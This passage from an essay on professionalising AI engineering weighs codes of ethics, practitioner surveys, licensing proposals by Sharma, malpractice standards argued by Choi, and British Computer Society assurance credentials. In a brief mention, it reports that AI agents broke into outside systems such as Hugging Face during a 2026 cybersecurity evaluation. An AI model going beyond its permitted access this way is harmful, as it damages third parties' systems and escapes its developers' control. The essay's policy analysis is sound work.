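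As an alternative, Gogoll and colleagues want development teams to identify the values at stake in a product, examine them using ethical theory and build the result into the design. They limit this deliberation to how a product is built. In their example of a care robot for the elderly, society and management decide whether the robot should exist, and the developers decide matters such as whether it needs to store video of its patients. For AI developers, however, the most serious question is often whether to release a system at all. Clause 1.03 gives the engineer a say in that decision, which this kind of team deliberation mostly would not.

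Mittelstadt explains why similar principles have worked better in medicine. Doctors share an aim, the patient's health, and have a fiduciary duty to put the patient's interests first. Developers in private companies serve employers whose main duty is to shareholders. Medicine has also long revised its norms after disasters, as with the Nuremberg Code of 1947, which followed Nazi experiments on prisoners. AI developers come from many disciplines and have no such common history. Ethics committees and professional boards have learned to turn medical principles into everyday rules, while AI companies have no proven method of doing so. Finally, a negligent doctor can be sued for malpractice or lose the license to practice.

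The Software Engineering Code partly supplies the common aim, since its first principle is the public interest. But the ACM and IEEE cannot make a duty legally binding by putting it in a code. Mittelstadt also considers their codes short and theoretical compared with the American Medical Association's, which covers a wide range of practices in detail.

Mittelstadt's comparison gives reason to doubt that enforcement alone would fix the code. A disciplinary board could fairly punish an engineer who skipped a test that everyone in the field runs, but it would struggle to decide whether a reviewer had a well-founded belief that a frontier model was safe, because experts still disagree about how much evidence that takes. Punishing the reviewer anyway would mostly teach engineers to avoid signing anything. Mittelstadt recommends licensing developers of high-risk systems, but he also wants to shift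 attention from individuals to the companies that constrain them.

### What engineers do with their concerns

If unenforced ethics were worthless, engineers who raised concerns would rarely change anything. *Who Speaks for Ethics?* (Olson, Fischer and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 217 software practitioners, 57% of whom reported ethical issues in their employer's software. Of the 181 who answered a further question, 68 (38%) said their employer had asked them to work on software they considered unethical.

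About a quarter of the practitioners who had reported issues (30 of 121) said they could rarely or never intervene. Similarly, 31 of 116 said that sharing their views with senior colleagues had rarely or never influenced the final product. The other 85 saw an effect more often, apparently without any disciplinary body to back them. Commercial pressure made things harder. Where the top priority was meeting release deadlines, 14 of 22 respondents said it interfered with ethical considerations.

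These percentages do not describe the whole profession. The respondents came from a paid online panel, and more than half were either white men from richer countries or Black women from poorer ones. The survey also had no question about whether anyone had appealed to a code. Olson and colleagues also draw on a 2023 study by Widder and colleagues, which found that engineers often had to rely on personal initiative to get past obstacles in their organizations. That is harder for engineers who cannot afford to lose their jobs.

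Evidence about AI work is thinner. For *An Empirical Study on Decision-Making Aspects in Responsible Software Engineering for AI*, Rani, Mohammadi and colleagues (2025) interviewed seven practitioners, surveyed 51 and checked their findings with four industry experts. They concluded that companies do too little to turn ethical guidelines into working procedures. However, only about a quarter of the survey respondents worked on both software and AI, and the researchers found many of them through their own contacts.

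Researchers can now study the instructions developers write for AI coding agents, as well as developers' survey answers. In *Ethics by Configuration*, Gao, Banyongrakkul and colleagues (2026) examined 40,079 instruction files from 8,893 public software projects. They found statements matching at least one of Australia's eight AI ethics principles in 39.4% of the files. Many required the agent to get a person's approval or to report its work honestly. But the statements mostly concerned developers and maintainers, less often the users of the finished software, and rarely society or the environment.

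Gao and colleagues counted ordinary good practice as ethical if it matched a principle, and they did not test whether agents obey the rules. Even so, the pattern is a problem for defenders of the code. Developers readily write rules that protect their own projects, but those rules hardly mention the public, which the Software Engineering Code puts first. The study also points to a kind of enforcement that no professional society has over people, in which developers use permission settings to block agents from taking some forbidden actions.

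### A text to teach and to appeal to

Defenders can reply that punishment was never the main purpose of a code. Gotterbarn describes codes as a way to guide practitioners and educate them and the public about the profession's standards. Anderson, Johnson and colleagues, writing about an earlier version of the ACM Code, note that professional associations have traditionally used codes to regulate their members, but present that version as a set of personal commitments that people of integrity honor. On this account, the 2018 experiment tested the wrong thing, because neither developers nor medical students can be expected to become ethical professionals by reading a page of principles before a questionnaire.

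The code may also help an engineer who has already decided to refuse an order. If she tells her manager that clause 1.03 does not allow her to approve the software, she is appealing to her profession's standard and not just her own conscience, and her colleagues can cite the same clause. McNamara and colleagues mention this use of codes in their review of earlier research, but their experiment could not show whether a code helps people resist pressure from a manager, because the participants faced none.

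According to McNamara and colleagues, Volkswagen's software engineers raised objections with their managers but did not take their concerns to the authorities. A code that told them to do so might have made them more willing, or it might equally have made no difference to people who feared for their jobs.

But a shared text is useful only if people know it, and just 39 of the 105 professionals in the experiment knew that the ACM had a code of ethics. When AI company employees demanded a right to warn the public in 2024, they appealed to neither the ACM Code nor the Software Engineering Code. Engineers can appeal to the code, but so far there is little sign that they do.

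Researchers could test the claim about teaching by randomly assigning engineers to a course built on the code or to an equally long ethics course without it. Months later, both groups would review software with a hidden safety defect while a manager pressed them to approve it. The study would need about 340 engineers in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between approval rates of 38% and 28%. The two groups together would be more than six times the number of professionals in the 2018 experiment.

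Researchers could test whether the code helps engineers refuse work by comparing refusals that cite it with refusals that cite only the engineer's own judgment. They would need to record whether the manager backs down, whether colleagues join the refusal and whether the engineer suffers for it. Testing the effect of enforcement would need a separate comparison, for instance between employers that write the code into their contracts and discipline people who break it, and similar employers that only recommend it.

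## The view that AI engineers should be licensed

A license would give a code of ethics the penalty it lacks, because an engineer who lost the license could no longer do the work. A certificate shows competence, but nobody needs one to work. Hadley (2022) explains in *Prioritizing Policies for Furthering Responsible Artificial Intelligence in the United States* that state law usually governs licenses in the United States, while boards or professional organizations award certificates.

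Licensing people also differs from approving AI models. Senator Adam Schiff's proposed MONITOR Act would require developers to obtain approval before they release an advanced model, as Transformer reported in *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). The regulator would assess the model regardless of who built it, whereas a licensing board assesses engineers, often years before there is a product to examine.

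### The exam that few engineers took

Texas became the first US state to license software engineers in 1998, the year the ACM and the IEEE Computer Society approved their code. According to Hadley, licensing was unpopular with practitioners, and the ACM opposed it as "premature" and unlikely to solve the problems of software quality and reliability. The IEEE later supported it. In *Software Malpractice in the Age of AI*, Tobey (2018) quotes the IEEE as saying in 2012 that software engineers should be licensed, just as doctors, accountants and nurses are.

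The National Council of Examiners for Engineering and Surveying (NCEES) writes the exams that US states use to license engineers. It agreed to develop one for software after ten state licensing boards wrote in support, according to C+S Engineer's *NCEES approves new P.E. exam in software engineering*. The exam began in 2013. Its first five sittings drew 81 candidates in total, and 19 people registered for April 2018. NCEES reviews any exam that attracts fewer than 50 first-time candidates over two consecutive sittings. In February 2018, its board decided to end the software exam after the April 2019 sitting.

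This record is weaker evidence against licensing than it looks. Hadley mentions broad exemptions in Texas, limited enforcement and little interest in other states, so most software engineers could work without taking the exam. The license was in practice close to an optional certificate, and the fact that hardly anyone wanted it doesn't mean a compulsory license would lack candidates. But the episode does suggest that engineers will not volunteer for licensing in large enough numbers to create a licensed profession. A legislature would have to impose it, perhaps against the wishes of many of the engineers it covered.

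### Sharma's proposal

In *AI's Hippocratic Oath* (2025), Chinmayi Sharma, a law professor at Fordham University, proposes a compulsory license for AI engineers. Only licensed engineers could build commercial AI products. Researchers in laboratories and contributors to open-source projects would not need a license, just as a physician who studies new treatments in a laboratory is not practicing medicine. Training a model would count as AI engineering, and the licensing board would decide whether compiling the training data or testing the model would count too.

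The board would be federal, because AI products cross state lines. Engineers and members of the public would sit on it, and Sharma suggests practicing engineers should not form a majority. Together with professional associations, the board would set technical and ethical standards far more detailed than the ACM Code. Her model is the manual psychiatrists use to diagnose mental disorders. Thousands of experts spent six years on one version of it, reviewing research, testing draft standards in the field and inviting public criticism.

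Colleagues or members of the public could report an engineer to the board, which would investigate and hold hearings. Its penalties would range from censure and fines to the loss of the license. Sharma concedes that state medical boards often tolerate poor care because they lack money and staff. She therefore proposes funding the AI board generously, opening its proceedings to scrutiny and giving enforcement to a separate agency, such as the Federal Trade Commission.

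Sharma also wants one person to answer for each product. In 1981 a walkway collapsed in a Kansas City hotel and killed 114 people. The main engineer argued that each engineer was responsible only for his own part of the work. A committee of the American Society of Civil Engineers held instead that the engineer whose seal approves the final design is responsible for all of it. Sharma would apply the same rule to whoever gives final approval to an AI product. Her rule would go further than the Software Engineering Code, which makes engineers fully responsible only for "their own work".

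Sharma argues that licensing would shift power from companies to engineers. A hospital cannot order a doctor to see twice as many patients if that would mean giving negligent care. Similarly, if the profession prohibited the open release of highly capable models, Meta could not make its engineers release one. Employers would probably pay for their engineers' malpractice insurance, which would give them a financial reason not to demand reckless work.

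The argument is persuasive because licensing could make it harder to replace an engineer who refuses to approve a model. Today, her manager can ask someone else. Under Sharma's plan, any replacement would also need a license and would risk losing it by approving the model. But this works only if the standard is definite enough that the replacement would expect to lose a disciplinary case. If the standard merely repeated that engineers need a well-founded belief in a model's safety, the manager could probably find a licensed engineer who had one.

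Sharma is less convincing when she argues that licensed engineers could easily leave large companies and compete with them. She herself quotes the view that AI depends on resources that a handful of large firms own and control. A license would help an engineer impress investors, but it would not provide the data centers needed to compete.

Chinmayi Sharma's proposal has reached Congress only as testimony. David Evan Harris, a policy adviser, raised it at a Senate Judiciary subcommittee hearing, according to Fordham University's *Fordham Professor Chinmayi Sharma Imagines a Hippocratic Oath for AI*.

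In 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into outside systems, including those of Hugging Face and, reportedly, an Australian government health portal. Gosier interviewed Sharma that October for *To Ensure AI Safety, a Hippocratic 'Oath' for Developers* (2026). Sharma, who had not expected rogue AI so soon, said that a license would let engineers dissent from an order without having to resign, but that licensing was "not a quick fix". Engineers would first need to meet freely, share information and gain skills, she said, because that is how professions develop. Sharma's own article describes a similar sequence, in which university programs and professional associations come before licenses. On this timetable, licensing would come too late to affect the models that companies are training now.

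Her exemption for research might also have applied to the break-ins, because the agents reached Hugging Face during a cybersecurity evaluation, not through a product on sale. If the board decided that testing was not AI engineering, the people who ran that evaluation would not have needed a license.

### Choi's route through the courts

Bryan Choi, a professor of law and computer science at Ohio State University, would start with judges instead of a licensing board. He explains the law in *Software Professionals, Malpractice Law, and Codes of Ethics*, published in Communications of the ACM. When a home inspector misses a serious defect and the buyer sues, the jury decides whether the inspector took reasonable care. Even if the inspector followed the industry's standard checklist, the jury may find the checklist inadequate. When a patient sues a doctor, the jury may ask only whether the doctor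 followed practices that other doctors accept. US courts reserve this second standard, called customary care, for professionals.

Courts have mostly refused to extend malpractice liability to software developers. The leading case is *Hospital Computer Systems v. Staten Island Hospital* (1992), in which a federal judge in New Jersey wrote that "a profession is not a business". The judge listed the marks of a profession, including long formal training, a license, an ethics code stricter than the market's, a system of discipline and a duty to put social responsibility before money. Software developers did not meet this description.

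Choi writes that every court asked to hold programmers to a professional standard of care has refused, but Tobey found a few exceptions. In 1989 a federal appeals court applied such a standard to computer consultants, although a later court played the decision down because the consultants worked for an accounting firm. Tobey expects courts to come under pressure to do the same as AI takes over the work of doctors and accountants, because patients will still be harmed and the programmer may be the nearest person left to hold responsible.

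In Choi's view, the judge's list describes the habits of high-status occupations and does not explain why anyone should get special treatment in court. He proposes three conditions instead:

- practitioners have to rely on judgment because the science of their field is uncertain;
- because of that uncertainty, even competent practitioners sometimes cause serious harm;
- society cannot do without the service.

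Choi thinks software developers meet all three conditions. Electricians do not qualify because they largely agree on how to prevent fires, and tiger keepers do not because society can manage without them. Choi's *AI Malpractice* (2024) finds AI development a closer case.

AI developers use their judgment to choose training data, learning algorithms and the settings that control training, often by trial and error. No theory predicts which settings will work best. But Choi points out that the range of sensible choices is fairly narrow, that much of the data work is routine, and that developers can measure a model's accuracy on examples it has not seen. He therefore expects experts to agree on standards more easily than they have for ordinary software.

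This account fits an image-sorting program better than it fits a frontier model. Choi acknowledges that the open-ended output of generative systems is much harder to test. Deciding whether a frontier model is safe also takes much judgment, as the disagreements between Anthropic and its outside reviewers showed in 2026. AI development meets this condition more clearly now than when he wrote.

AI development also meets the condition that some harm is unavoidable, except where someone intends the harm, as with an app for making fake pornography of real people. A model only approximates the world, so it will make some mistakes however careful its developers are. For example, a self-driving car may crash even if nobody was negligent.

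Choi had the most doubt about necessity, because most AI services in 2024 improved on existing ones and communities could ban them without hardship. He compared AI to early aviation, when US law held aircraft operators strictly liable, so they had to pay for the harm they caused however careful they had been. He recommended strict liability for AI too, until society came to depend on AI.

That dependence has grown quickly, and AI agents now write much of the world's new software. But the public depends on existing systems, and this doesn't mean it needs new ones quickly. A hospital might struggle if its AI tools disappeared overnight, while the public would lose little if a company released a new frontier model three months late. Courts could reasonably treat maintaining essential AI services as professional work and still hold companies strictly liable for harm from new frontier models.

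### What customary care would do for a code

Choi argues that a code of ethics would gain legal force once courts recognized a profession. Many people in computing assume that a stronger code will eventually persuade courts to grant that recognition, which Choi calls "exactly backward". At present, following a code gives an engineer little protection, because a jury can still find her conduct unreasonable. Under customary care, the case would depend on whether she followed the profession's accepted practices. A code that reflected and guided those practices could then shape engineers' legal duties, even without a disciplinary board.

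Developers also could not use contracts to escape malpractice claims, so a disclaimer like the one for the radiotherapy software in Panama would not protect them.

But a code would gain this force only if engineers already followed it. If reviewers regularly approved models without good evidence of safety, a court applying a standard of customary care would judge them by that practice rather than by clause 1.03.

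Customary care would also prevent juries from finding an industry's usual practice negligent. Suppose that every frontier company tests its models for two weeks before release, and that one model injures people because of a flaw that a longer test would have revealed. Under ordinary negligence, a jury could decide that two weeks was too short and that the whole industry had been careless, but under customary care it could not. Choi accepts that professionals may protect one another, but thinks that some accountability is better than none where outsiders cannot reliably tell whether an injury resulted from poor work or bad luck.

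That bargain looks worse for frontier AI than for medicine. Hundreds of thousands of doctors shape medical custom, but only a handful of companies can build frontier models, and all of them face commercial pressure to release quickly. Choi adds that some leading AI researchers warn that their own work could threaten human society, and that it is odd for courts to defer to a profession whose leaders doubt it can govern itself.

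Sharma welcomes customary care because it would protect diligent engineers from unfair lawsuits, but she thinks courts will not grant it without licensing. Choi holds that a license is neither necessary nor sufficient. Sharma's prediction has more support. In 2014 a federal court rejected a software malpractice claim partly because Missouri law generally limits such claims to licensed fields. Choi's argument is about what courts should do, and they have not done it except in a few old decisions.

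### Objections to a license

Critics of licensing ask what the exam would test. The ACM thought it was too early to license engineers who build ordinary software, and Hadley observes that data scientists are still defining their field. Choi doubts that AI developers agree on enough standards. Sharma replies that the field's immaturity is the reason to organize it. Doctors prescribe some drugs without knowing why they work, and standards can forbid the worst practices long before experts agree on what developers should do instead.

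She is right about the worst practices, such as testing a model on its own training data. But an exam on those practices would not guarantee sound judgment about frontier models, which is what the public would most want from a license. Six years would also be too long to spend on a manual for techniques that change within months.

It is also hard to specify who needs a license. Large teams build AI systems, and Hadley argues that incidents can rarely be traced to one person. If everyone who prepares data or runs a test needed a license, the scheme would cover many routine jobs. If only people who train models needed one, a company could give the important decisions to unlicensed staff. Sharma would let the board adjust the definition over time. It would be simpler to license only the people who approve a release or a risky test, since her rule already makes the final approver responsible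 for everything. Mittelstadt's proposal to license the developers of high-risk systems is similarly narrow.

Economists and lawyers have long objected that licenses keep competitors out without improving the service. Sharma cites several, including Morris Kleiner, Aaron Edlin and Rebecca Haw. Edlin and Haw point out that US states require on average ten times as many days of training for cosmetologists as for emergency medical technicians. But they concede that some licenses improve safety enough to justify the cost, and Sharma argues that AI is a good candidate for licensing because customers cannot judge its quality. She also relies on a 2015 Supreme Court ruling that exposed state licensing boards to antitrust claims, but it may not support her argument much because the board she proposes would be federal.

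Large firms could benefit even if the board were honest. They can pay for training, exams and insurance more easily than a start-up can, and they employ many of the experts who would write the standards. Sharma herself makes this argument against licensing companies or models, saying it would draw talent toward the dominant firms. Her remedies are public members on the board, outside enforcement and licenses that belong to individuals. These would reduce the firms' influence over discipline more than their influence over the standards, because outsiders would still depend on the firms' engineers to explain what was technically possible.

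A company might also move its work to a country that requires no license. Sharma did not answer this objection directly in her interview but acknowledged that China produces comparably powerful models and that the United States will not slow down unless its rivals do. Congress could require a licensed engineer to approve any model sold in the United States, wherever its developers worked. That would protect American customers better than a rule about who may train models in the United States, but it would not stop a foreign model from harming people elsewhere or breaking into American systems.

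The newest objection is that AI agents increasingly do the engineering, so licensing people would test the wrong party. Bellack (2026), in *AI-driven tech layoffs suck, but might lead to certification*, replies that architects are responsible for buildings they don't construct themselves. Future engineers would similarly write specifications for agents and check the results. Bellack thinks this strengthens the case for a license, because one engineer with many agents can do far more damage than a beginner fixing minor bugs. Agents are also taking over the simple tasks on which junior engineers used to learn. Architecture firms start trainees on analysis and drawings, which licensed architects review, and software companies could do the same.

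The comparison with architects and builders supports licensing whoever is in charge, but checking an agent's work is harder than the comparison suggests. A builder who departs from an architect's plans usually leaves something that an inspector can see. With an agent, even the engineer who approves the work can do so without noticing some of the choices the agent made. A licensing exam would have to test whether an engineer can set limits on agents and judge evidence about their work, and people are only beginning to learn how to do either.

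### A credential for the people who check AI

The British Computer Society has taken a middle position on licensing. On September 24, 2026, its deputy president, Emma Logan, told a conference in Edinburgh that AI needed professional standards like those of medicine, law and engineering, and she cited the Hugging Face break-in (O'Sullivan, 2026, *AI industry needs to 'professionalise', says deputy president of Britain's chartered institute*). She emphasized assurance, which means checking whether an AI system is safe and does what its supplier claims. The society leads a government-backed consortium that is trying to lay the foundations of a profession for people who do this work. In O'Sullivan's account, Logan called for qualifications, standards and independent scrutiny, with regulation where necessary, but not for a legal ban on unlicensed engineers.

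This approach avoids several of the objections to a license. People can still work without a certificate, and a profession of people who check AI systems is easier to define than one that includes everybody who builds them. Hadley, who is pessimistic about licensing developers, likewise thinks that certifying or licensing AI auditors could help standardize their expertise.

The weakness of a voluntary certificate is that people can ignore it. Four out of five members who answered a survey by the society wanted recognized ethics training or certification in AI, but their answers did not commit them to getting it, and few American engineers took the software exam. Hadley also found little uptake of the commercial certificates in AI ethics that existed in 2022. Logan's best reason to expect more uptake is that company boards, governments and investors now want someone to check the systems they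 buy or fund. If they accepted assessments only from certified checkers, the certificate would matter even though no law required it. An engineer inside an AI company would gain less from it, because her employer could still overrule her and release the model.
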